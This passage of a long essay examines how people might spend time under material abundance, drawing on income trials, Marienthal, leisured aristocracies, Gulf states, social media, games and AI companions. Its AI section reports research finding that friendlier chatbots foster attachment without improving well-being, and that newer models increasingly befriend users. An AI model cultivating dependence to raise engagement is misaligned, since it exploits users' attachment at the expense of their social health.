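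The Manitoba records also include answers about home life that nobody had analysed before. Couples who received the payments were happier and more satisfied with their marriages, and they did more around the house. The women took part in more social activities and became 27% more satisfied with how the couple divided the housework. These results look much more like the care and company of an enlightened society than the OpenResearch diaries do, but they come from one province in the 1970s, when many more wives than today had little independent income.

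### A dividend for a whole community

All of the recent trials had an end date. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, has paid its members a dividend since the late 1990s, when it began to share out half of its casino's profits. Every member gets the same amount, whether or not they work, and the payments will continue as long as the casino makes money and the tribe chooses to share it. In the early years, each adult received roughly $4,000 a year.

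By luck, researchers had been following 1,420 children in the region since 1993, about a quarter of them Cherokee. They could therefore compare families before and after the payments began, with the non-Cherokee children as a control group. The economist Randall Akee and colleagues reported in 2010 that in the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. The chance that a child committed a minor crime at 16 or 17 fell by 22%. The researchers detected no drop in how much parents worked. The psychiatric epidemiologist Jane Costello and colleagues had earlier found fewer behavioural problems among children whose families the payments lifted out of poverty, though anxiety and depression changed little.

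Some details weaken the case for cash. The tribe holds children's shares in trust and pays them out at 18 to those who have finished high school, but at 21 to those who haven't, which gives them a strong reason to graduate. It pays adults in large instalments, and a 2011 study by the epidemiologist Tim Bruckner and colleagues found more accidental deaths than expected in the months when the money arrived. The casino also brought jobs and paid for public services, so the dividend was not the only change.

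Even so, a permanent payment to a whole community did not produce a generation that avoided work. The largest benefits went to people who were children when the payments began. A trial that pays adults for only three years could easily miss such effects.

### The town without work

The most famous evidence of decline comes from Marienthal, a factory village south-east of Vienna. Almost everyone there depended on one textile works, which closed in 1929 and 1930. A team including the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had no member in regular work. Jahoda and her colleagues sympathised with the Austrian labour movement, which had long demanded shorter hours so that workers could read, organise and educate themselves, and unemployment had now given the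 villagers time to do these things.

Instead, they did less of almost everything. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Political and social clubs lost members. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60%, despite a discount for the unemployed, while those to a lighter paper from the same party fell by only 27%.

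The researchers hid at a window with a watch and observed people on the main street. More than half of the men, but only about one woman in ten, stopped at least three times along a stretch of about 300 metres, and the men also walked more slowly. Many men no longer carried a watch. When the team asked villagers to fill in hourly time sheets, the men struggled to remember what they had done. For the late morning, one man wrote that noon had come round in the meantime. The women were short of time because they still had homes to run on very little money, yet many said they would go back to the factory if they could.

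Jahoda later turned these observations into a general theory of employment. The obvious purpose of a job is pay, but she argued that it also supplies five things that people need and rarely arrange for themselves:

- a timetable for the day
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a part in some shared purpose
- status and an identity
- a requirement to be active

If she was right, a society of well-paid idlers could end up like Marienthal, only better fed.

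But Marienthal was also very poor, and its families received small benefits that ran out. Jahoda and her colleagues sorted the families by how well they were coping, and the order matched their incomes almost perfectly. Families they called unbroken had 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, resigned families had 30, those in despair had 25 and the apathetic had 19. The psychologist David Fryer later argued that unemployment harms people mainly through poverty and uncertainty, which stop them from planning or acting on their plans. The relief rules also enforced idleness. The authorities stopped one man's payments because he had taken money for playing his mouth organ.

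Pensioners are also hard for Jahoda's theory to explain. Like the unemployed, they lose the timetable and colleagues that come with a job, yet their life satisfaction in Britain is high. They could be finding substitutes in grandchildren and clubs. They may also keep their status, since few people think less of a 70-year-old for having no job.

### A guaranteed job in the same place

In October 2020, the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for more than nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2022) explain in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* that participation is voluntary and nobody loses benefits for refusing. Participants get up to eight weeks of training, then either a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work in a new social enterprise that does gardening,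 carpentry, renovation and childcare. Some designed their own projects.

To measure the effects, the two economists paired the participants and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. They also compared the municipality with similar towns. In the 2025 version of the study, Kasy and Lehner found that taking part improved economic and non-economic well-being but not physical health. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply, with no sign that other people lost jobs as a result. The non-economic gains were in the areas that Jahoda's theory predicts, including daily structure, social contact and a sense of shared purpose.

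Kasy and Lehner found that people still waiting to start their guaranteed jobs already reported better well-being, higher status and a stronger sense of inclusion than similar people in other towns. They had no timetable or new colleagues yet, so these can't have been the cause. Knowing that the town had a place for them may have helped, but so may the prospect of a wage, and the experiment can't separate the two. Comparing the guaranteed job with a cash payment of the same size would do so, but the programme had no group that received only cash.

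Creating jobs might work for today's unemployed, who can see that their neighbours want the gardening done. It is less clear that a job would give anyone status if everyone knew that a machine could do it better for almost nothing.

### When everyone else still has a job

These results suggest that mass idleness is less likely than many people fear, at least when the money is modest and jobs are available. They also cast doubt on the idea that people would choose self-improvement if they could afford it. The adults who took up learning were mostly in the German trial, and they already had work and savings. Real decline appeared only in Marienthal, where people lost their income, occupation and standing together, and the apathy was worst among the poorest.

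Almost all of the people in these studies lived among others who went to work. Lottery research can isolate the effect of money only if a windfall reaches one person and doesn't change the economy around her, but abundance would reach everybody at once.

A day off is worth less if all your friends are at work, so people might take far more leisure, and enjoy it more, if everyone were free. But recipients may also have stayed active because the people around them admired work. In the OpenResearch trial, those who got the larger payment came to value work more than the control group did, and to think worse of people who didn't work. If nobody had a job, that attitude might die out within a generation, or it might survive and leave most people ashamed of themselves.

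A few cases did cover whole communities. Forget's *The Town with No Poverty* (2011) describes a guaranteed income for which every resident of Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, was eligible in the 1970s. The Cherokee dividend goes to every member of the tribe. But neither payment was large enough for most families to give up work. In Marienthal nearly everyone was out of work, but they were poor, and people elsewhere in Austria still judged men by their jobs. None of these communities had both ample money and free time. Aristocrats and other leisured classes came closer, since they had money and peers who were also free during the working day.

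## How leisured classes have spent their time

A few groups have had money, free time and high standing for generations. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, finds that they mostly filled their days with gossip. She argues that people who get no dignity from work get it from belonging to a group, and then put great effort into defending the group and their own place in it.

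### Versailles and the salons

Louis XIV moved the French court to Versailles in 1682. The court's most famous witness, the duc de Saint-Simon, arrived in 1691, left in 1723 and wrote at length in retirement, according to History Today's *Gossip or Chronicler?* By Collier's account, he spent most of his life on disputes over rank, such as which families could use a heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and whether anyone's clothes hinted at a change of allegiance.

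At the court of Louis XIV, respect depended on being close to the king. Saint-Simon, in *The Court of Louis XIV*, explains that Louis didn't have enough real favours to keep everyone eager, so he invented imaginary ones. Every night, after his prayers, he named the courtier who would hold his candlestick. At meals and in the gardens he looked to see who was missing, and if someone later asked him to help an absentee, he would reply, "He is a man I never see." He employed many spies, and he made expensive habits so fashionable that courtiers overspent and came to depend on him for money.

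The sociologist Norbert Elias built a theory on this evidence in *The Court Society*. According to *From Week 3*, a set of University of Oregon teaching notes on the book, Elias thought that nobles had once ranked one another by ancestry, wealth and power in their home provinces. At Versailles, closeness to the king mattered more, and the cost of living there kept the nobles in a "gilded cage". He also thought court etiquette helped teach Europeans not to respond to insults with violence.

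Court life gave courtiers a strict timetable, constant company and a rank to defend. They did not become apathetic as people in Marienthal did, which fits Jahoda's theory. According to a description in Hanover College's *Accounts of Louis XIV*, anyone with an almanac and a watch could tell from three hundred leagues away exactly what the king was doing.

In eighteenth-century Paris, people went to salons to eat, gamble, act in plays and be witty. The historian Antoine Lilti, in *The Kingdom of Politesse*, thinks the salons' reputation as places where aristocrats and philosophers discussed the great questions is largely a myth. Of the hundred or so guests on one hostess's list for 1779, that of Mme du Deffand, one belonged to the Academy of Sciences and three were men of letters, including a duchess's secretary. Almost all the others came from the highest nobility. Contradicting another guest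 was bad manners. When someone asked Mme Geoffrin about the works of two authors, one rude and one charming, she said she would never read either but guessed that the charming man's were better. People respected hostesses for their tact but mocked women who published books.

A review of Lilti's *The World of the Salons* in Reviews in History objects that he relies on the kind of anecdote and satire he warns against, and that he takes quotations out of context. For example, he quotes a duke who told Mme Favart that in "society" one must be sociable and defer to superiors, but the duke was writing to her about business, and the "society" was the theatre company where she acted. In *The Age of Conversation*, in the London Review of Books, the historian David Bell agrees with much of Lilti's account but gives some salons more credit. Diderot and d'Alembert were regulars, and much of the *Histoire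 des deux Indes*, an early attack on slavery and empire, took shape in salon discussions.

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different salons. Lilti found 62 salons in police reports from 1774 to 1789, but historians usually write about around six literary ones.

### Charity boards and a Boston neighbourhood

Collier's modern example is a group of upper-class women in a Midwestern city, whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander interviewed for a book published in 1984. Almost none of them had ever worked or expected to. They entertained, supported their husbands and made sure that their children married suitable people. They still had plenty of time, which they spent on the boards of operas, orchestras and hospitals, raising money mainly from other rich people. About a third disliked the work but did it anyway. None of them seemed to care much whether it achieved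 anything, and one admitted that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying".

These women got their social standing from family and from belonging to the right circle. *Talk About Country Clubs* (Sherwood, 2004) quotes one of them as saying that you go to private school "to be separated from ordinary people". Their clubs turned away anyone who was not "congenial", and established company wives taught new ones how to behave. Similar behavior appears earlier in *Betty Ann Tittle Tattle Reproduces the Upper Class*, a study of Kansas City between the wars. It opens with a 1932 magazine sketch in which two women kiss sweetly at a tea party, though one is about to blackball the other from a bridge club.

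Collier's last group, second-generation Italian Americans in Boston's West End, was poor. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958. They usually had insecure manual jobs, but they saw work as a necessary evil and got no status from it. Their lives centred on the same few siblings, cousins, in-laws and old friends, who met in one another's apartments after work and talked late into the night.

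A West Ender earned respect by being loyal and good company, and was ridiculed for being different. According to Commentary's *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of Gans's book, a man who preferred serious television drama to boxing had to give in to his friends' taste, and people disapproved of anyone who saved money instead of spending it on entertaining. Boys bullied classmates who did too well at school. Gans liked the West Enders, but thought them more conformist than the suburbanites other writers of the 1950s complained about. West Enders also distrusted anyone who tried to lead, so they never managed to organise against the city's decision to demolish the neighbourhood.

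### Why standing might make people clannish

Collier's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone needs the respect of their peers, and a way of understanding where they stand in society.
2. Work lets people earn respect from strangers for what they do.
3. Without work, their standing depends on whom they know and which group they belong to.
4. What one member does then affects the reputation of all the others, and so does the choice of whom to admit.
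5. Groups therefore police their members and keep outsiders out.

She has decent evidence for the second step. In the late 1930s the American government paid out-of-work writers to record the life stories of thousands of elderly people. A 2025 analysis of these stories unexpectedly found that work mattered as much in them as family and community did. Even people without a vocation valued their skill, pride in a job well done, and recognition from bosses and colleagues.

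The historical cases are weaker support for the rest. Courtiers at Versailles competed for things the king controlled, including a lot of money. Around 1680 the grand master of the royal household received 3,600 livres in wages and another 56,800 in other income from the post. According to the Centre de recherche du château de Versailles' *Econoble*, recent historians, including Jeroen Duindam and Leonhard Horowski, reject the idea that the court was a gilded cage and argue that court life was a way to gain power, honours and wealth. If they are right, Versailles would be a poor guide to life without work, because intrigue was the courtiers' career.

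Bell points out that few of France's hundreds of thousands of nobles ever lived at court. Many of the men who did were soldiers. In the provinces, nobles ran their estates for profit and led the development of mining and metallurgy.

Memoirs add to the problem because a quarrel, even over a hat, gave a duke more to write about than a pleasant day spent reading. Saint-Simon was also out of favour. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of Elias, he received one ceremonial task in three years after slightly offending the king. Collier concedes that he was one disappointed man, but replies that Catherine the Great, who was far more curious and open-minded, describes much the same gossip in her memoirs of St Petersburg. This gives Collier's argument some support, but Catherine was also living at a court and trying to survive there.

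The Midwestern women depended on husbands who worked, and were "subservient" to them, according to Temple University Press's summary of Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class*. Their upbringing had steered them away from careers. Committee work may be what capable people do when nobody expects anything else of them. If so, it tells us little about people who could do whatever they liked.

Gans thought the West End's suspicion of outsiders was mostly a sensible response to long poverty and was fading as conditions improved, which makes the neighborhood harder to use as evidence about life under abundance. The people who wanted office jobs and suburban houses had also already left by the time he arrived.

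Collier also cites Adam Smith, who thought commerce had made real friendship possible. When people needed allies and relatives to survive, every friendship was partly a transaction, and wages freed them to choose friends because they liked them. But a secure income would do the same. Collier answers that people who get their whole identity from their relationships are dependent again, even if they are well fed. Her answer depends on her third step, which seems to me the weakest, because people can earn respect for what they do without being paid for it, as good amateur cellists do.

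### Scholars, reformers and Spartans

Some leisured people earned respect through study. Aristotle held that we work in order to have leisure, much as we make war in order to have peace, and that the best uses of leisure are study and politics. The English word "school" comes from *scholē*, the Greek for leisure. Henry Cavendish, one of the richest men in Britain, weighed the Earth in a building at his house. He avoided company and was so shy that he ordered his dinner by leaving notes. Charles Darwin's father accused him as a boy of caring only for "shooting, dogs, and rat-catching", but Darwin, who never had to earn a living, went on to spend his time on science.

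Some people with private incomes also spent their time on social reform. Florence Nightingale had an allowance from her father, and Jane Addams used an inheritance to open Hull House, which served poor immigrants in Chicago. Well-off women were prominent in American charity, temperance and suffrage campaigns, according to Publishers Weekly's *Women and the Work of Benevolence*.

The Junior League, the exclusive club to which nearly all of Ostrander's women belonged, began the same way. Mary Harriman, a 19-year-old debutante, founded it in 1901 with 80 other young women to improve the health and literacy of immigrants in New York (Princeton Info, *No More Kid Gloves, Just Rolled-Up Sleeves*). Early members ran play groups in settlement houses and visited immigrant families. During the First World War, 126 of them served in France with the YWCA, and others worked through the influenza epidemic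 that followed (VCU Libraries, *Association of the Junior Leagues of America, Inc*). They were much like the women Ostrander met in their class and the amount of free time they had, but they used that time very differently. Perhaps by the 1980s paid professionals had taken over the hands-on work, or women like Harriman had careers.

Nobody has counted properly, but these people must have been a small share of the leisured. John Bateman's 1883 directory of British landowners listed about 2,500 people with at least 3,000 acres. If a hundred of them had done serious scientific work, which is a generous guess, that would be 4%. Scholars and writers made up a similar share of Mme du Deffand's guest list, and the four of them were there partly as entertainment. In Athens, most citizens worked on farms or in workshops, and the leisure that Aristotle praised belonged to a minority and depended on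 slavery.

Sparta is a better test, because there the whole citizen class had leisure. A subject people, the helots, farmed the land, and citizens were not supposed to practise a trade. They spent their time on military training and communal dinners, and a man who couldn't pay his share of the dinners lost his citizenship. Aristotle complained that the Spartans had trained only for war and did not know how to use leisure when peace came. He wrote that by his time fewer than a thousand citizens were left. But the Spartans also had to hold down a large and hostile population, which would push anyone towards military training.

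A small minority can still matter greatly to everyone else. Biology would have developed differently if Darwin had needed a job. But an enlightened post-scarcity society needs most people to live like this, and the gentleman scientists show only that some people will. Their fame also makes them seem more typical of the leisured classes than they were, the opposite of the bias in the memoirs, because we remember Cavendish but forget the many landowners who spent the same years shooting pheasants.

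### Leisure as display

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich take up pastimes such as studying Greek and Latin or shooting game to show that they are rich enough to waste time. Because other people don't see most of a gentleman's leisure, he needs lasting evidence of it. Dead languages, perfect manners and well-bred dogs all provide that evidence, because they take years to acquire and earn nothing. His wife and servants can also be idle on his behalf, which shows that he is even richer.

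Veblen thought people also dislike feeling useless, so the leisured class disguises its idleness as purposeful activity. He described organisations whose charitable aims exist mainly in their official titles, and whose members travel and talk a great deal. The women in Ostrander's study described something very similar 85 years later.

If Veblen is right, leisure stops signalling status once everyone has it, and people who want to show off must find something still scarce, such as a house on the lake or, in the relational sector, the attention of a human tutor. What people can afford matters less if Collier is right, and the circle of cousins will keep judging its members however rich everyone becomes.

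The evidence for Veblen's view is mixed. Saint-Simon's complaint that Paris now judged a man entirely by what he spent on his table and other luxuries is consistent with it. But Sherwood notes that the old American upper class looks down on flaunting money, and that pupils at the best boarding schools wear shabby clothes. A follower of Veblen can answer that shabbiness is a subtler form of display, but any clothes could be explained that way.

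A leisured class might show off its free time in one country but be embarrassed by it in another. In experiments published in 2017, Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan found that Americans gave higher status to a person who was always busy at work than to one with plenty of leisure, while Italians did the opposite.

### Citizens of the Gulf states

Citizens of the Gulf oil states may be the closest present-day example of a leisured class. Collier has heard that the men there might not be expected to work, and says she is still looking for good ethnography on them. Some ethnography exists, along with surveys and health data, but time diaries are scarce.

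Gulf governments have shared out much of their oil money through state jobs, which also weakens their citizens' political leverage. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state. In 2016 the Saudi civil service minister caused an outcry by saying on television that government employees worked for no more than an hour a day. He was probably exaggerating, but many of these jobs do seem to provide an income and a recognised place in society while leaving much of the day free.

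Citizens also do less housework than their incomes alone would suggest. Human Rights Watch reported in 2010 that Kuwait had more than 660,000 migrant domestic workers for about 1.3 million citizens, or one for every two. Kuwaitis could therefore largely avoid the chores that ate into British men's extra free time. However, their leisure depends on other people's labour, and that affects how they see themselves. In *Walls Built on Sand* (1997), the anthropologist Anh Nga Longva describes how being Kuwaiti became a rank in itself, and citizens marked it by wearing national dress among the foreigners who outnumbered them. This fits Collier's account of exclusive groups well, but it would be harder to feel superior to machines that did the same work.

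A study of 168 countries, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2018, estimated that 67% of adults in Kuwait got too little exercise, the highest share of any country studied, against 28% worldwide. About a quarter of adults in Kuwait have diabetes. Wealth and servants can't explain all of this, because fierce heat and cities designed for cars must also play a part.

In most Gulf states women outnumber men at university, often by a wide margin, and girls do better at school. Natasha Ridge, in *Education and the Reverse Gender Divide in the Gulf States* (2014), points out that boys can get secure jobs in the army or police without much education, so they have little reason to study. Girls have fewer such openings, and a degree gives them some independence. The young people with the easier path to an income studied less, which is discouraging for anyone who expects security to free people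 to learn.

The government of the United Arab Emirates designed schools to produce enterprising citizens. In *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017), the political scientist Calvert Jones found that pupils at these schools became more patriotic, but also more convinced that they had a right to a government job.

Kuwaiti men spend many of their evenings at a *diwaniyya*, a regular gathering in a room that a family keeps for visitors. They drink tea, gossip, and talk about politics and business. These gatherings resemble social life in the West End, but the groups could organise. After the emir suspended parliament in 1986, the campaign to restore it met in *diwaniyyas*. So a society built on personal ties need not be as helpless as Gans's neighbours were.

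Pascal Ménoret's ethnography *Joyriding in Riyadh* (2014) describes a grimmer case, young Saudi men who skid cars at high speed in front of crowds, sometimes fatally. They talk about *tufush*, a feeling somewhere between boredom and rage. Ménoret doesn't think wealth spoiled them, though their joyriding can look like a degenerate outcome. Many came from poor families who had recently moved to the city, and they could see others getting rich from land and connections that they didn't have.

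Fear of gossip restricts how people in the Gulf behave. Jane Bristol-Rhys, who taught at a university in Abu Dhabi, describes in *Emirati Women* (2010) how fear for the family's reputation limited where her students went and what they did. These restrictions are older than the oil money, and poorer countries nearby have similar ones, so a lack of work can't be the main cause.

People may also be obeying rules that few of them support. In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most of the men privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and a few months later their wives were more likely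 to have applied for a job outside the home. Saudi women's participation in the labour force has since risen from under 20% in 2017 to about 35% in the early 2020s, as the government relaxed its restrictions and encouraged employers to hire women, so the earlier rate may have understated how many women wanted to work.

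## Short video, games and AI companions

Courtiers, clubwomen and Kuwaiti civil servants had to fill their free time with whatever company and amusements they could find. Anyone with a phone now has more films, songs, games and jokes than they could get through in a lifetime, and much of it is free. Entertainment is already close to abundant, so we can see what people do with it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the number of social media users at over 5 billion and their average use at more than two hours a day.

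Two hours of viewing a day is little evidence of a degenerate outcome by itself, since people may want to spend their evenings this way. Whether the outcome is degenerate depends on how far their viewing differs from what they would choose on reflection.

### How a feed picks the next video

A short-video app chooses from millions of clips. Its software predicts how long a particular viewer will watch each one and whether she will like or share it, then plays the clip with the highest score. The company also tests design changes. It might start videos automatically for half of a large group of users, require the other half to tap, and keep whichever version leads to more viewing.

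Both methods rely on revealed preferences. If the man who would rather be playing his guitar watches 40 minutes longer when videos autoplay, the company records a success. His regret the next morning doesn't appear in the data. The product can drift away from what he would choose on reflection even if nobody at the company wishes him harm.

Researchers can check how far a feed has drifted by asking people what they think of its choices. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed Twitter users the posts the site's algorithm had picked for them, along with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm picked more angry posts about political opponents. Users did not prefer its political selections, but they slightly preferred its selections overall, so following revealed preferences did not fail completely.

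Allcott and colleagues point out that an entertaining feature and an addictive one can both increase viewing time. People would want more of the entertaining feature in the future, but would want to restrict their future use of the addictive one. A company or a court can't distinguish the two by viewing time alone. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial.

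### How much scrolling people would rather not do

The best measurement comes from a 2020 trial by Allcott and colleagues. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers. More than half thought they used their phones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that heavy use is partly a habit.

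Another random group got a feature that let them set daily limits on their own use, starting the next day. In this group, 89% set limits, their use fell by 22 minutes a day, and they were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. This suggests that many of them expected to exceed their planned use, since someone who always follows her plans has no reason to restrict herself in advance.

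Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model of temptation and habit and estimated that app use would fall by 31%, or 48 minutes a day, if people had no trouble with self-control. The estimated reduction was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook ads, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. But the trial ran before short video spread to every platform, and the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to match the US population. If 31% is roughly right, people with perfect self-control would still use social media more than two thirds as much.

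People regret much of their social media use, and giving it up makes them feel slightly better. Before the 2018 American elections, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, which they spent partly with family and friends and partly watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile. In a trial of about 35,000 people before the 2020 election, five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. The German basic income raised life satisfaction more than four times as much.

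These gains are small for something that takes up so much of the day, perhaps because social media does little harm to most adults. But someone who quits while their friends stay also loses touch with them, and that loss could hide much of the benefit.

### Why students stay on apps they would pay to abolish

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two effects. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, to have the other students at their university deactivate too. The students had a financial reason to answer truthfully.

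In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that, on average, TikTok users wanted to be paid $59 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone quit, including themselves. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

When everyone is on TikTok, a student whose values match the averages for the app would be $59 worse off if she alone quit, but $28 better off if everyone did. She can decide only for herself, so she stays, as does everyone else who reasons the same way. On a campus of 10,000 such students, each makes the best choice available to her, but together they are $280,000 worse off over four weeks than if nobody had the app.

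These students turned down $50 to leave TikTok partly to avoid being the only one who misses out, and they would miss out only because the others are on the app. An economist who took their refusal as evidence that TikTok was good for them would overlook this. As with cram schools, a society can become something its members don't want, and this could happen even if everyone had perfect self-control.

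The sums are less certain than the logic. None of the students had experienced a campus without TikTok, and a month-long break with all their friends may sound better than it would be. Some may also have wanted the plan as a way to restrain themselves. A sizeable minority would rather keep the app, which the averages don't show.

### Video games and young men's jobs

Games might draw people away from work as well as from friends. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, the economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst try to explain why working hours fell by 12% among American men aged 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2015, but by only 8% among men aged 31 to 55. From the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s, the younger men's gaming rose from about 2 hours a week to 3.4.

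Men without jobs have more free time, so they may have gamed more because they worked less. To separate cause from effect, the four economists estimated how people divide up additional free time. For young men, gaming and leisure computer use were a "leisure luxury", which means that when their free time rises by 1%, the time they spend on these activities rises by more than 1%. Gaming had grown faster than this would predict, and the economists attributed the excess to better games. They then calculated how much these improvements would raise the value of an hour off, and therefore reduce the hours that men wanted to work. Their 2017 draft estimated a reduction of 1.5% to 3%, which would explain between 38% and 79% of the gap between younger and older men.

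That last step is a calculation from a model, since no experiment randomly assigned better games to some men. In a 2020 review of why employment had fallen in the United States, Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney gave most weight to Chinese imports and industrial robots, and judged the evidence on leisure technology too preliminary to support a conclusion. Young men's employment also recovered much of its earlier decline by 2019, while games kept improving and Americans spent more time on them. This counts against the theory, because if games had been a strong reason to stay out of work, a better job market should have had more trouble drawing men back.

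The young men also reported being happier than young men had been in the early 2000s, although many of those without jobs were living with their parents. By their own standard they were not obviously wasting their lives, but a man who is content to play games and live with his parents at 25 may feel differently at 40.

I think the "leisure luxury" finding is more useful for predicting life under abundance than the disputed finding about jobs. Young men with more free time spent a disproportionate share of it on games, and abundance would give them far more free time.

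### Who talks to AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, comfort or romance. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same share of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 4% of the British adults had done so every day, and most of those who used AI for these purposes used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

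In an American survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center and Elon University's poll, 27% of adults who use the internet had social interactions with AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of AI Companions*. Many of them reported benefits such as comfort and good advice. But more than a third thought their chatbot agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen loneliness in the years ahead (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

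AI companions have not replaced friends on any large scale. In the Gallup survey, 93% of young people had a close friend whom they saw mostly in person. Those who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness, even after Gallup adjusted for other differences, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out companions. NDTV's *More Connected, More Lonely?* reports that short videos were the only online activity associated with lower well-being after adjustment, but cause and effect are unclear here too. Six in ten respondents often or always scrolled when they felt lonely, so the loneliness may well come first.

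### What happens when researchers assign a chatbot

Random assignment could show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, a result that critics of companions often cite. But the researchers randomised only whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might well talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

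Two smaller trials did have a control group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word-game players were more likely to have kept playing than the Replika users were to have kept chatting, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

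In the other trial, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students offered Sam less sympathy in return. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The students with human partners were also the most likely to continue afterwards.

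So far this is reassuring, since people tried the simulated friend and preferred the real one. But new students surrounded by other new students have unusually good alternatives, and a housebound widower might get more from Sam.

Kirk and colleagues found a more worrying pattern. They adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to vary its friendliness, from cold and formal to a version that joked, confided and claimed feelings. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and those who talked to friendly versions were more likely to want an AI companion in future. A month of conversations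 with the friendly versions did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting something from liking it, because addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. But many people with the cold versions showed the same pattern, and the friendly versions added only about one case for every 23 people. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some sadness at an ending is normal.

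The result is more serious because companies usually train models on ratings people give after a single conversation, when friendliness is most appealing. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models did steadily more to befriend users. The typical 2025 model was approaching the moderate setting that produced the most attachment.

All of these trials added a few minutes of conversation to people's days. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. About half, chosen at random, stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants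 knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. If the longer break had no effect, chance would still produce an initial difference in loneliness at least this large about three times in a hundred.

Hardly anyone in this trial was using AI for company, and about 84% said they used it mostly for productivity. When they lost access to it, they asked other people for help. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a leaking tap may ring her brother-in-law, and then they talk about his holiday. These results suggest that some friendships depend on small favours, and that machines that supply everything would remove the need for most of them.

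### Video made to order

Instead of only recommending existing videos, a feed could in principle generate the clip that a particular viewer is most likely to keep watching, then adjust the next one according to how she reacts. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated clips, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app that let users make such clips and put themselves and their friends in them. Sora passed a million downloads in under five days.

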